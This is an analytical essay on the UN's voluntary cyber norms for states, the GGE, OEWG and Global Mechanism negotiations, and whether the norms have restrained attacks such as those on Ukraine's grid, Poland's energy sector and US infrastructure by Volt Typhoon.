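Suppose ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, shuts down the largest hospital in one country, and investigators trace it to servers in another.

The victim's government might turn first to norm (f). It would have to show that the other government carried out the attack or knowingly supported it, and that the attack was contrary to international law. The second condition weakens the norm considerably, because the experts wrote in 2015 that norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits. A government that considers its operation lawful can therefore also claim to have respected the norm. States disagree about the law even in peacetime. Tikk and Kerttunen report that the British government regards sovereignty as a principle rather than a rule that a state can break, while China and Russia treat it as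 absolute. Norm (f) also covers only damage and impaired services. If the intruders had copied the patient records and left the hospital running, the norm would probably not apply.

The experts also did not define critical infrastructure. Each state decides which of its sectors are critical. A shared list would have been difficult to agree on, because economies differ widely and governments don't like to reveal their weak points. A hospital is an easy case, since the 2021 experts named health care as an example, along with energy, water, finance, transport and elections. A film studio would be harder, because the victim could call it critical after the attack and the attacker could reply that nobody had said so before. But a fixed list might have implied that sectors left off it were acceptable targets. To avoid that implication, the experts added that their examples did not condone attacks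 on other sectors.

If a criminal gang acted alone, norm (c) looks more promising, but it contains the word "knowingly". Without that word, a state would have been responsible for every server on its territory, most of them privately owned, and might have felt obliged to monitor them all. The 2021 guidance confirms that states need not monitor all ICT activity, but they are expected to act once they become aware of a problem or another state notifies them in good faith. The victim can therefore notify the other government so that it can no longer claim ignorance. That government should acknowledge receipt, but this does not mean it agrees with the contents, and it can still say that it looked and found nothing.

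Norm (c) has another gap because it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which in the usual legal sense are breaches of international law by states. A gang with no government behind it commits a crime instead. The 2021 experts tried to close the gap by mentioning non-state actors in the guidance. Norm (h) fits the hospital case better. Under it, states should respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity against critical infrastructure, even if there has been no internationally wrongful act. The guidance for this norm is also modest, since the helping state is not expected to achieve any particular result.

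All 11 norms use "should", which made them acceptable both to states that did not want new law and to states that could not yet comply. So if the second government refuses, the victim cannot take countermeasures on the basis of the norm alone. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that international law allows in response to a breach. The experts used stronger language where they thought the law was settled. In the 2015 section on law, they wrote that states "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts, and in the same sentence that states "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts. The EU and Iran, which seldom agree on these subjects, both maintain that the duty behind norm (c) is legal. Israel and Portugal have treated it as voluntary, according to Kastelic.

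No UN body has the task of determining who attacked the hospital. Under norm (b), states are only expected to consider all relevant information. The United States, Germany, France and Switzerland treated attribution as a national decision in the second OEWG or explained how they make it. Cuba, China and Pakistan called for an impartial international mechanism. An expert group that needed consensus could hardly have created one over the objections of states that wanted to keep the decision for themselves. Without such a mechanism, each government decides for itself who attacked it. The victim may have good evidence that it cannot publish without exposing its intelligence sources, and the accused state can dismiss an accusation made without that evidence as a political smear.

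The experts did not set a standard of proof either. Russia later argued that a state making an accusation "must" prove it with indisputable technical facts. Kastelic points out that this goes beyond the wording Russia's own expert had accepted in 2015 and 2021, which was that accusations "should be substantiated". A victim that had to meet Russia's standard could rarely accuse anyone. States in the second OEWG argued over attribution at length, but their final report of 2025 does not record the discussion.

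## How did closed expert groups become a permanent forum for all states?

The 2015 experts had left out the word "self-defence". The fifth expert group, which met in 2016 and 2017, could not easily do the same, because its job was to explain how the law applies to cyber operations. The group failed to agree on a report, which led to a quarrel over who should negotiate and in what kind of group.

### What the experts disagreed about in 2017

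They disagreed mostly about what a state may do after another state has attacked it. *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations* (Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to disagreement over measures against a wrongful act and over self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. A 2019 account by Allison Pytlak, a cyber policy specialist at the Stimson Center, adds international humanitarian law as another point of dispute.

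A state may use force in self-defence only after an "armed attack", and the experts debated whether a cyber operation could ever be serious enough to count as one. Countermeasures cover less serious cases, which are far more common. For example, if a foreign agency wiped a country's tax records, that country might disable the servers the agency had used, an act that would ordinarily be unlawful. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian networks unless those networks have become military objectives.

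According to Pytlak, the United States and western European states insisted on acknowledging a right to countermeasures. Russia, China, Cuba and others argued that affirming humanitarian law and the UN Charter's rules on force would militarise cyberspace.

The objection is weak against humanitarian law, which only limits the harm in wars already under way. It is stronger against self-defence and countermeasures. Each state would judge for itself who had attacked it, so an agreed right to respond would be most useful to states with good intelligence services and strong armed forces, and most dangerous to a weaker state that one of them wrongly accused. Pytlak also links the dispute to the members' unequal military and cyber capabilities. This explanation fits Cuba better than Russia or China, which may simply have wanted to deny the United States a legal justification for retaliating.

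Pytlak notes that when the 2013 and 2015 groups reported, no state seemed to deny that self-defence could apply to a cyber operation on the scale of an armed attack. Some states may have changed their minds by 2017, but more likely they already disagreed in 2015, since that year's experts had taken such care to avoid the word "self-defence".

### Two resolutions in 2018

In late 2017 states could not agree to set up another GGE, and delegates in the First Committee discussed other formats. The following year Russia, the traditional sponsor of the ICT resolution, submitted a draft that asked for a new GGE and listed norms for it to discuss. Some of the norms came from a code of conduct of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body whose members include Russia and China. Many states saw the code as a way to undermine human rights online, and Russia replaced those passages with extracts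 from the GGE reports. It also proposed an OEWG instead of a new GGE.

Russia argued that an open group would be more democratic and inclusive, and a GGE of 25 states does leave out 168 UN members. But Russia's first draft that year had asked for a GGE, so inclusiveness was probably not its only motive.

The United States responded by submitting a competing resolution for the first time. The draft followed the style of earlier ICT resolutions and called for another GGE, which would consult states outside the group through regional meetings. The United States and its allies accused Russia of picking convenient language from the GGE reports and misrepresenting it. The selection mattered because the experts had often accepted a sentence only with the qualification next to it, so a list that left out the qualification could upset their compromise.

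Neither side gave way, and in December 2018 the General Assembly voted to adopt both drafts. Russia's resolution 73/27 created the OEWG, and the American resolution 73/266 created the GGE.

### Why the rival groups agreed in 2021

The two groups could easily have produced contradictory reports. Gavrilovic and colleagues say the groups avoided this because their chairs cooperated and many countries worked constructively in both.

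The groups' rules probably mattered as much as goodwill. Both groups worked by consensus, and every state with an expert in the GGE could also sit in the OEWG, so neither camp could use its preferred group to pass a text the other had refused. Both groups also started from the earlier GGE reports. The OEWG finished in March 2021 and reaffirmed those reports, including the statement that international law applies. The GGE finished in May and added the OEWG's report to the agreed texts it built on.

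Agreement was easier because neither group settled the questions that had divided the experts in 2017. Still, the OEWG let every member state take part in reaffirming norms that only 20 had drafted.

In December 2020, before the first OEWG had finished, the Assembly had already created a second one for 2021–2025. A year later the United States and Russia jointly tabled resolution 76/19, which endorsed both reports and confirmed the new OEWG as the only continuing process. Russia got the format it wanted, but the norms that Western governments wanted to protect remained intact.

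### The second open group, 2021–2025

Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired the second OEWG for its full five years. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, counted 3,210 statements by states over its 11 sessions. They think the long mandate allowed more sustained discussion than earlier groups had. States could return to a subject each year and add a little to the agreed text.

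States added ransomware, for example, to the group's 2023 progress report after an attack crippled ministries in Costa Rica in 2022 and the government declared an emergency. By doing so, they acknowledged ransomware as a matter of international peace and security, according to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*. They added commercially available hacking tools in 2024 and, towards the end, AI security and safety.

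The group's most practical product was the directory of contact points, with a standard template for messages. The 2021 GGE had encouraged states to name contacts at the policy, diplomatic and technical levels. States could agree on the directory without settling what the law allows, because joining it commits a government to very little.

Listing contacts in a directory does not guarantee that they will answer. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), from EU Cyber Direct, a European research programme on cyber diplomacy, includes making the directory a working crisis tool among the tasks still ahead. Russia also wants to improve the directory, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) from NAIIS, a Russian information security association that takes part in the talks.

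#### Who else may attend

Companies, universities and campaign groups wanted a place in the talks, and states disagreed over how much access to give them. Non-governmental organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council had an established way to take part. The second OEWG admitted others only if no state objected, so one government could keep out a security company or research institute that all the others wanted to hear. An objecting state did not have to give a reason.

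Canada and Chile led a cross-regional group of states that wanted a more open procedure for the permanent forum. They obtained some consultation between the chair and the objecting states, but a single state could still exclude an applicant.

#### The Programme of Action

States argued longest over what should follow in 2025. France and Egypt had proposed a Programme of Action, a permanent forum that would focus on helping states carry out norms they had already accepted. The EU backed it. Russia and its partners wanted a permanent OEWG, and China suggested a mixture, with general plenary sessions and separate sessions on particular subjects.

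States were partly arguing about the agenda. A forum devoted to carrying out existing norms would tend to leave less room for new ones, and much less for the binding treaty that Russia wanted. A permanent OEWG would let states keep discussing both. The United States and Russia had ended the rivalry between formats in 2021, but separate permanent bodies could have revived it.

The compromise was the Global Mechanism, a single body whose plenary covers the same subjects as the OEWG. Its smaller thematic groups come from the Programme of Action and work on practical problems that involve law, norms and technical assistance together. France was still arguing for such groups in the last week of talks, as a way to close gaps in capacity, implementation and inclusion, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

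#### What states gave up in July 2025

The OEWG adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, earlier on the last day than many delegates had expected. Both camps had made concessions.

| Proposal | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| A voluntary checklist for carrying out the 11 norms | Left out; the Global Mechanism may finish it |
| A thematic group on international law | Dropped |
| An end to single-state objections to non-state participants | Objections stay, with consultations afterwards |
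| A UN fund for capacity-building | Unresolved |
| New norms or a binding treaty | None; states repeated that new norms could develop over time |

RUSI reports that states removed the checklist as part of a compromise over the language on new norms. This was surprising because the checklist had wide support and only explained how to follow norms that every state had accepted. It drew on guidance from the 2021 GGE and on a list by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Under consensus, states that wanted new norms could block a useful tool until they got something in return.

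States dropped the group on international law because of the older dispute over whether existing law is enough. Supporters of a treaty complained that other states did not take them seriously, while their opponents wanted to discuss only how existing law applies. RUSI calls the final report significantly watered down, which seems right on substance. Its achievement was institutional, since all member states accepted one permanent forum during the war in Ukraine and avoided another pair of competing groups. The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, which Singapore tabled.

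### The Global Mechanism begins

The Mechanism runs in five-year cycles. It holds a plenary and meetings of its two thematic groups in each of the first four years, and a conference in the fifth to review how it works. Under the plan for the first cycle, one group covers specific security challenges and the other covers capacity-building. The chair changes every two years.

A permanent body does not have to negotiate over its replacement, which took up much of the OEWG's time. But EU Cyber Direct points out a drawback of permanence. The OEWG's deadlines forced states to settle, and a delegation that can come back next year has less reason to compromise this year. The review conference may add some pressure, but it is four years away and the Mechanism continues whatever happens there.

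#### March 2026: procedure first

The organisational session on 30 and 31 March showed how easily disputes over procedure could dominate the Mechanism's work. The Mechanism confirmed that it would make all its decisions by consensus, then failed to adopt an agenda for its first plenary. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia and Iran wanted one item to follow the 2024 agreement on the Mechanism more closely, while the EU and Canada saw the change as a renegotiation. The United States preferred to leave the agenda to the July plenary.

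Russia also questioned how the UN's disarmament office had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador. It demanded that states approve the thematic groups' leaders by consensus. Iran supported this demand, pointing out that an early draft of the OEWG's text had let the chair appoint the leaders and that negotiators had removed the sentence. The argument was reasonable, but a deleted sentence does not prove that states agreed on the opposite. Egypt and Senegal warned that further delay would waste the months before the plenary.

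Russia had taken nearly the reverse position in June 2021, at the start of the second OEWG, when it proposed exempting procedural matters from the consensus requirement. A state's view of consensus seems to depend a good deal on whether it expects to be in the majority.

López consulted widely and then named the leaders herself. Australia and Egypt lead the group on security challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on capacity-building. The appointments stood, although Nicaragua and Venezuela still objected to the method in July and China said that nobody had ever appointed such facilitators without consensus in the cyber talks. A consensus rule can stop a body from deciding, but it is less effective when the chair treats the decision as hers and most delegations support her.

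#### July 2026: the empty seats

The first plenary opened on 20 July and immediately adopted an agenda for both 2026 and 2027. It spent the rest of that morning discussing the organisations that were missing. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of the 92 organisations that had applied to attend could not, and that Russia alone had objected to 43 of them. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organisations that states had blocked, but diplomats gave the same figures in the meeting.

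In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, Russia's delegate said that the organisations it had rejected made unfounded political accusations about cyber attacks or spread propaganda, and complained that others had kept out Russian groups. The rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gave Russia some basis for its objections, because they require participants to stay apolitical. But they also encourage states to use objections "judiciously", which is hard to reconcile with 43 objections in the first round. The rejected applicants included a university law centre in Poland, and Britain said six of them had taken part in the OEWG.

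Western states also used the procedure. The EU blocked Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under EU sanctions, because of its links to the Russian security service. The EU published its reasons, which the rules do not require. López had spoken to all eight objecting states before the plenary, and none changed its position.

Kiribati made the best practical argument for letting more organisations in. Large governments can call on their own companies and universities, but a small island state has few experts and often depends on organisations that other states had excluded. Kiribati accepted that any state may object to an organisation taking part and asked only that the objecting state explain why. China replied that it supported the participation of non-governmental organisations in principle, provided they met the agreed criteria.

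The dispute then spread to the thematic groups. Canada, Britain and others read the 2025 agreement as letting objections bar organisations only from formal meetings, so blocked organisations could still attend the thematic groups, which were informal. China, Iran and Cuba wanted the same rules for both. China argued that states would have little confidence in results from a group with looser procedures, and that the groups might become mere workshops.

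#### Threats, AI and the thematic groups

Russia kept pressing for binding agreements and made a new proposal for cyber exercises under UN auspices to train developing countries. Most of the debate on threats concerned ransomware, critical infrastructure and AI. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) cites France, Japan and Brazil among the states that described AI as a force multiplier that finds software flaws faster, makes phishing more convincing and helps attackers with few resources.

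States also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate talks elsewhere in the UN, including those on the impact and governance of AI. The request is compatible with discussing how attackers use AI, but it discourages the Mechanism from taking up AI governance more generally. One of the other UN processes, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, had held its first session in Geneva two weeks earlier. López co-chairs it, which might help it and the Mechanism exchange expertise, though EU Cyber Direct expects the two to run in parallel unless states deliberately connect them.

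The choice of topics for the thematic groups raised the consensus question again. Germany and the Republic of Korea favoured ransomware and critical infrastructure, which many delegations had mentioned. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, China objected that choosing topics because they had more support would turn consensus into a kind of voting. Brazil and Kiribati were more concerned that the plenary should have a clear way to take up the groups' recommendations.

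Critical infrastructure became the common theme of the two groups. Australia and Egypt's group covers the threats that new technologies pose to it, and Malaysia and the Netherlands' group covers the basic capacities that states need to protect it. López proposed topics at the end of August, began assembling a pool of experts in September and circulated guiding questions in mid-November. Neither group had met by 5 December 2026. Their first meetings are due to run from 7 to 11 December in New York.

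## Have the cyber norms changed how states behave?

Outsiders cannot tell whether the norms have changed how states behave just by watching governments, which hide most of what they do in cyberspace and say even less about operations they plan and then cancel. If military lawyers stopped an attack on a foreign power station because of norm (f), the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, outsiders would see nothing, just as if nobody had planned an attack.

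The incidents that do become public are hard to interpret too. Governments can take years to name a culprit, and the accused state usually denies involvement. James Lewis, in the RUSI commentary, estimates that perhaps 50 countries have offensive cyber capabilities. As that number grows, attacks could become more frequent even if each state showed more restraint than before. Researchers also can't observe how states would have behaved without the norms.

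An internal record of officials dropping an operation because of a norm would be strong evidence that the norm had an effect, but governments seldom release such records. If states spared protected targets when an attack would have helped them and they had little retaliation to fear, that would also suggest an effect. New laws and procedures can show that a government is carrying out its duties under the norms, provided it would not have adopted them anyway. Public accusations that cite a norm are weaker evidence that attackers have changed their behavior, because they show only how victims talk about attacks.

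### Russian attacks from 2015 to 2022

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms, hackers cut the power in parts of Ukraine. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) says the attack affected more than 230,000 people and identifies the attackers as Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Norm (f) clearly protects power grids, and Russia's expert had accepted it six months earlier. But the shared date is a coincidence, and the attack is a poor test of the resolution because the intruders had already been inside the power companies' networks for months.

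Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but Western governments took much longer. The EU sanctioned the Russian unit in July 2020, and in October the United States charged six of its officers over this and other attacks. The American charges were based on domestic criminal law, so prosecutors did not need the UN norms.

NotPetya, released in June 2017, was malware that looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and caused billions of dollars in damage. Eggenschwiler (2020), in *Non-State Actors and Norms of Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace*, names it among the attacks that spurred calls for restraint. In Ukraine it disrupted banks and public services, which norm (f) covers, and spreading it through a software update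 went against norm (i), on the supply chain. Norm (f) is harder to apply to the damage elsewhere, because it covers only intentional damage and the attackers may not have meant the malware to travel so far.

In February 2018, the United States and the United Kingdom blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised consequences, but did not mention the norms in its statement. The United States imposed sanctions a month later.

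On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian military and civilians across Europe used the network, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. In May, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia, and the EU said the attack was contrary to expectations of responsible behaviour that all UN members, including Russia, had set.

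The Viasat attack was not clearly a breach of norm (f), which covers only acts that violate a state's legal obligations. Russia's invasion broke the UN Charter, but the law of war judges each attack separately, and a communications network that the enemy's army relies on can be a lawful target. *Space Cybersecurity Norms* (2023) argues that general cyber norms are not a promising way to protect satellites, because of how states already behave and because the strongest cyber powers disagree about what the norms should contain. It also describes the norms as still to be defined, although they had been written down eight years earlier.

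### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national emergency response teams, investigated the attacks and compared them to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the data-wiping malware. Investigators found traces of intruders there from as early as March 2025. The intruders were particularly interested in industrial control systems, but investigators could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout.

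Officials described a greater danger than the investigators did. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska found that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The half a million customers in its report buy heat rather than electricity. The attack on the heating plant was still serious, although it failed.

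Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, first blamed Sandworm, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska instead matched the attackers' servers and hijacked routers to a different group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It judged the malware's resemblance to Sandworm's tools too general to prove anything, but could not rule out that Sandworm had taken part. The dispute was over which Russian agency was responsible, and under the norms a state answers for all its agencies. But if specialists can disagree about the agency after weeks with the evidence, an accused government has plenty of room to dispute other parts of an attribution.

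On 13 July 2026 the EU and the United Kingdom formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack. The EU's statement, *Cyber / Russia*, from its diplomatic service (the EEAS), called on all states, including Russia, to adhere to the UN framework and its norms. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU and NATO statements. The British announcement called the attack reckless but did not cite the norms.

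The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, in what EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) describes as the EU's largest sanctions package for cyber activity. The United Kingdom sanctioned 24 people and organisations. The EU did not put Centre 16 itself on the new list, according to *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, and Vladimir Putin had called the European accusations baseless the month before. The Global Mechanism opened its first plenary a week after the sanctions, but it has no power to investigate an attack or penalise a state.

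### Intruders who wait

The longest-running concern in the United States is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that has been breaking into critical infrastructure since at least 2023. American officials say the group is "pre-positioning", or gaining access now so that it can disrupt services later, perhaps during a conflict over Taiwan. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) points out that for years officials published little evidence about the group's methods.

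In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, published details of how the group hides. The intruders link hijacked routers and other devices into a chain, enter a target through it, erase their tracks and discard the chain. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including organisations in water, energy, rail and the emergency services. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) quotes the lead researcher, Michael Horka, as warning that this is not a complete count. The targets cluster in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have large military bases, and this supports the pre-positioning theory. But the intruders also stole military documents, and Horka thinks they were spying and preparing for conflict at the same time.

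Norm (f) does not clearly forbid any of this, because the intruders have not yet damaged anything or interrupted a service. Norm (c), which says states should stop others from misusing their territory, is not much help either, because the group's sessions lasted only about four hours on average. By the time one government had notified another about a hijacked router, the chain would probably be gone.

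The United States and China have argued at the UN about pre-positioning. In February 2025, according to RUSI, the United States condemned China's intrusions in the second OEWG. China replied by asking the United States to assure the world that it had never done the same. Lewis has since proposed a new norm under which states would not place malware on each other's infrastructure in peacetime for later use.

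So far American authorities have relied on technical and legal action. In early 2024 they disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon was using, and the group turned more heavily to its short-lived chains. In August 2026 they disrupted another China-backed operation, whose targets included the Department of Energy and power companies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Iran is also under suspicion. *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attacks on exposed industrial controls that began with one manufacturer's products and now extend to several.

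### What the studies have measured

Individual cases cannot show a trend, and the available counts are not much more useful for this. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 incidents involving critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. The centre believes that about 75 per cent of them were linked to hostile states such as Russia, China and Iran. So many incidents make it hard to argue that the norms have ended such activity. But an "incident" can be anything from a spy's foothold in a network to an attempt at sabotage, and the figure covers only one country in one year, so it cannot show whether states were more or less restrained before 2015.

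The German study *Transnationale Verantwortung und Normemergenz im Cyberraum* examined due diligence, the idea behind norm (c), using four short case studies and the Heidelberg Cyber Conflict Dataset, a collection of recorded incidents. It found the beginnings of a retrospective norm about a state's responsibility after harm has occurred, but hardly any prospective effect on what states do to prevent harm. The result is discouraging for norm (c), but it is little evidence about the other ten norms. Any such dataset also misses operations that stay secret, and a rise in recorded incidents may only mean that victims have become better at detecting them.

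*A UN Effect?* (Pawlak and Rupp, 2026) compares the EU's laws, policies and institutions with the norms and identifies 55 matching measures. The matches were strongest for positive duties, especially the protection of critical infrastructure, and weaker for duties to refrain from certain actions.

Pawlak and Rupp counted 55 measures that fitted the norms' aims, whether or not anyone had adopted them because of the norms, and the EU rarely presents the measures as contributions to the UN framework. Domestic practice can also shape the norms. Some states helped to write them by drawing on what they already did at home, so their later compliance is unsurprising. The study also leaves out national governments, which run Europe's armies and intelligence services. It is good evidence that the duties are practicable, but it cannot show that the norms have restrained anyone.

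Few governments have published a systematic account of their own record of carrying out the norms. Pawlak and Rupp list Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Russia, though Russia used a different list of norms. Czechia is the only UN member that has published its answers to UNIDIR's survey on carrying out the norms.

### The case for an effect

The clearest change is that governments now have a common vocabulary for condemning attacks. After an attack disrupted public services in Albania in 2022, the EU said in the EEAS's *Cyber-attacks* that such behaviour went against norms all UN members had repeatedly endorsed. France cited violations of the norms in its first public attribution, and Czechia has done so too, according to RUSI. A government that cites the norms does not have to persuade its allies that attacking a power grid is wrong, because the accused state has already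 agreed that it is. This makes joint statements and sanctions somewhat easier to organise. But the British announcement on Poland shows that governments can also act together without mentioning the norms.

The vocabulary works less well for espionage. On the day of the Polish attribution, the French foreign ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) condemned the FSB for spying on French ministries, including on email accounts at the armed forces ministry. Many states regard such spying as hostile, but none of the 11 norms clearly rules it out.

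The UN talks have also pushed states to explain how they interpret international law. RUSI's contributors regard these national positions as the second OEWG's main legacy in this area, and credit them more to side events and parallel discussions than to the formal sessions. The African Union and the EU each published a common position in 2024. Once a state has committed in writing to an interpretation of sovereignty or self-defence, it will find it harder to change that interpretation when it suits. The positions do not settle the disagreements between states, and some make them more visible.

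The practical measures are harder to judge. RUSI's contributors count the directory of contact points among the OEWG's key outcomes, but do not report how often anyone uses it or whether a call has ever calmed a crisis. Capacity-building has a clearer record. The EU pays for work on laws, incident response and protecting infrastructure in partner countries, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has trained officials to use its checklist for the norms. Better defences reduce the harm from attacks even if attackers ignore the norms.

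The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official* reports that an American official went further in early 2024, arguing that continuing attacks do not mean the norms have failed. This is reasonable up to a point. Laws against theft still establish who is in the wrong, even though people break them every day. But police and courts enforce those laws, while the victim of a cyberattack has to investigate it, decide who is responsible and impose any penalty itself.

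### The sceptics' case

Marconi and Greco (2025), in *Regulating Cyberspace*, write that the norms are largely ineffectual because no mechanism holds states accountable for harmful cyber operations. They cite earlier work by Lewis for this point, so the two sources are not independent, but the record of incidents supports it. In the cases from Ukraine to Poland, national governments and the EU imposed the penalties, often years later, and UN working groups imposed none. Lewis adds that violations of sovereignty in cyberspace are now routine and that governments have become used to them, but still expects norms to provide a framework for stability in the long run.

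Another objection concerns who takes part in the talks. *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?* (2020) notes that small states have pushed hardest for cyber norms and that the negotiations have been poorly connected to the people who conduct offensive operations. A promise made by diplomats at the UN will not restrain an intelligence service that never turns it into orders. Some governments may have passed their commitments on to their operators, but outsiders can seldom check.

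The limited restraint states have shown may have causes other than the norms. A spy who destroys a network loses access to it, and malware can spread back to the country that released it. States also fear retaliation. Russia cut the power in Ukraine, which had limited means of striking back, while the known Chinese intrusions into American utilities have gone no further than access and theft. Norm (f) protects Ukrainians and Americans equally, so deterrence explains the difference better than the norm does. The attack on Poland fits this explanation less well because Poland belongs to NATO, though the attackers may have expected a mild response to an attack below the level of war.

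ORF America's *In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms* takes this argument further, claiming that states' conduct in actual conflicts will shape the rules for military cyber operations more than any negotiated text. If so, each attack that goes unanswered weakens the written norms. But conduct alone does not show which acts states consider acceptable. Because of the 2015 text, other states can still call each attack on a power grid a violation, even after a series of attacks that might otherwise pass for normal practice.

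Russia's denials are at most weak evidence that the norms matter. Russia does not claim a right to sabotage heating plants, but governments have other reasons to deny sabotage, such as avoiding sanctions, and secret services denied their operations long before cyber norms existed. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on restraint. Their case is weaker on defence and cooperation, where governments are doing much of what the norms call for, even if the UN deserves only part of the credit.

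### The American deal with China

In September 2015, a few months after the expert group had agreed on its norms, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a bilateral commitment that neither the United States nor China would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. They did not rule out spying for national security. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the same principle that November.

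The pledge seemed to have advantages over the UN norms. It prohibited one fairly specific activity, both presidents had committed themselves in person, and the United States had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies in case the talks failed. But according to Lewis's account of the deal, published by RUSI, Chinese hackers resumed commercial spying after a few months and the United States did not object.

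Lewis attributes the collapse mainly to a disagreement over the national security exception. Both governments thought national security could justify spying on a company, but China argued that this included stealing commercial technology to build up its own industry. That reading exempted most of what the pledge was supposed to stop. The Chinese government was also unable or unwilling to control private hackers, who stole from Chinese companies as well as foreign ones.

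The American security company FireEye dated the change in Chinese behaviour earlier than Lewis does. It reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by China-based groups had been declining since mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and suggested Xi's military reforms and American pressure as possible causes. It is therefore hard to show that the pledge changed China's behaviour, as it is with the UN norms, even though this case involves only two states and one kind of theft.

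The 2015 deal between the United States and China failed with only two states involved, which makes it hard to blame the weakness of the UN norms on the size of the forum. The two states could not stop an exception from undermining their rule, and the rule lost its force once the injured state stopped complaining. Lewis still wants to turn the pledge into a UN norm, partly because commercial theft would be an easier place to start discussing espionage than military spying. States would first have to agree on what counts as national security, which the two countries did not manage in 2015.

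## What has the Security Council done about cyber attacks and about AI?

The Security Council has responded to cyber attacks and AI only by holding meetings. Unlike the UN working groups, it can order penalties, but it has never done so against a state over a cyber attack. As of March 2026, it had also adopted no resolution or presidential statement (a non-binding text that all 15 members agree on) on how states should behave in cyberspace, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). It has no text specifically on AI either.

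Security Council Report lists 23 Council meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025. Thirteen were Arria-formula meetings, informal gatherings that one or more members call and that cannot produce a Council decision. Only nine were formal. The Council has no standing agenda item on technology and receives no regular reports on it, so meetings usually happen because one member wants them, often an elected member during its month as president. The Council's attention to the subject can lapse when that member's term ends.

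### The cyber meetings

Spain and Senegal called the first Arria-formula meeting on cybersecurity in November 2016. Estonia, which had just joined the Council, organised the next in May 2020, on conflict prevention. Later meetings had narrower subjects. Indonesia chose attacks on critical infrastructure, and Estonia and the United Kingdom chose harm to civilians. In 2023 Albania and the United States called a meeting on how states should respond to attacks on infrastructure. Albania had cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyber attack the year before. More than 60 states spoke at a meeting that the Republic of Korea, Japan and the United States convened in April 2024, according to UNIDIR's *UN Security Council Arria Meeting on Cybersecurity* (2024).

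The Council has seldom discussed a particular cyber attack. In October 2019 hackers hit government bodies, courts, media and companies in Georgia. Georgia wrote to the Council the following February and called for an international reaction, but did not formally ask for a meeting. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised the attack on 5 March 2020 under "any other business", a slot in the Council's closed consultations. Members had apparently considered an open briefing first, and settled for the closed discussion partly because of the scale of the incident. The discussion had no formal outcome. Afterwards the three states told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia had denied in February.

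Other governments have written to the Council about cyber attacks. Iran has complained about Stuxnet, malware that targeted its nuclear facilities, and Albania about the Iranian attack. Security Council Report found that few such letters invoke Article 39 of the Charter, under which the Council can identify a threat to the peace, and that the senders generally don't ask for a meeting. So the veto only partly explains the Council's inaction. A victim of Russian hacking might well think it pointless to ask for a meeting because Russia has a veto, but Iran, the state Albania accused, does not.

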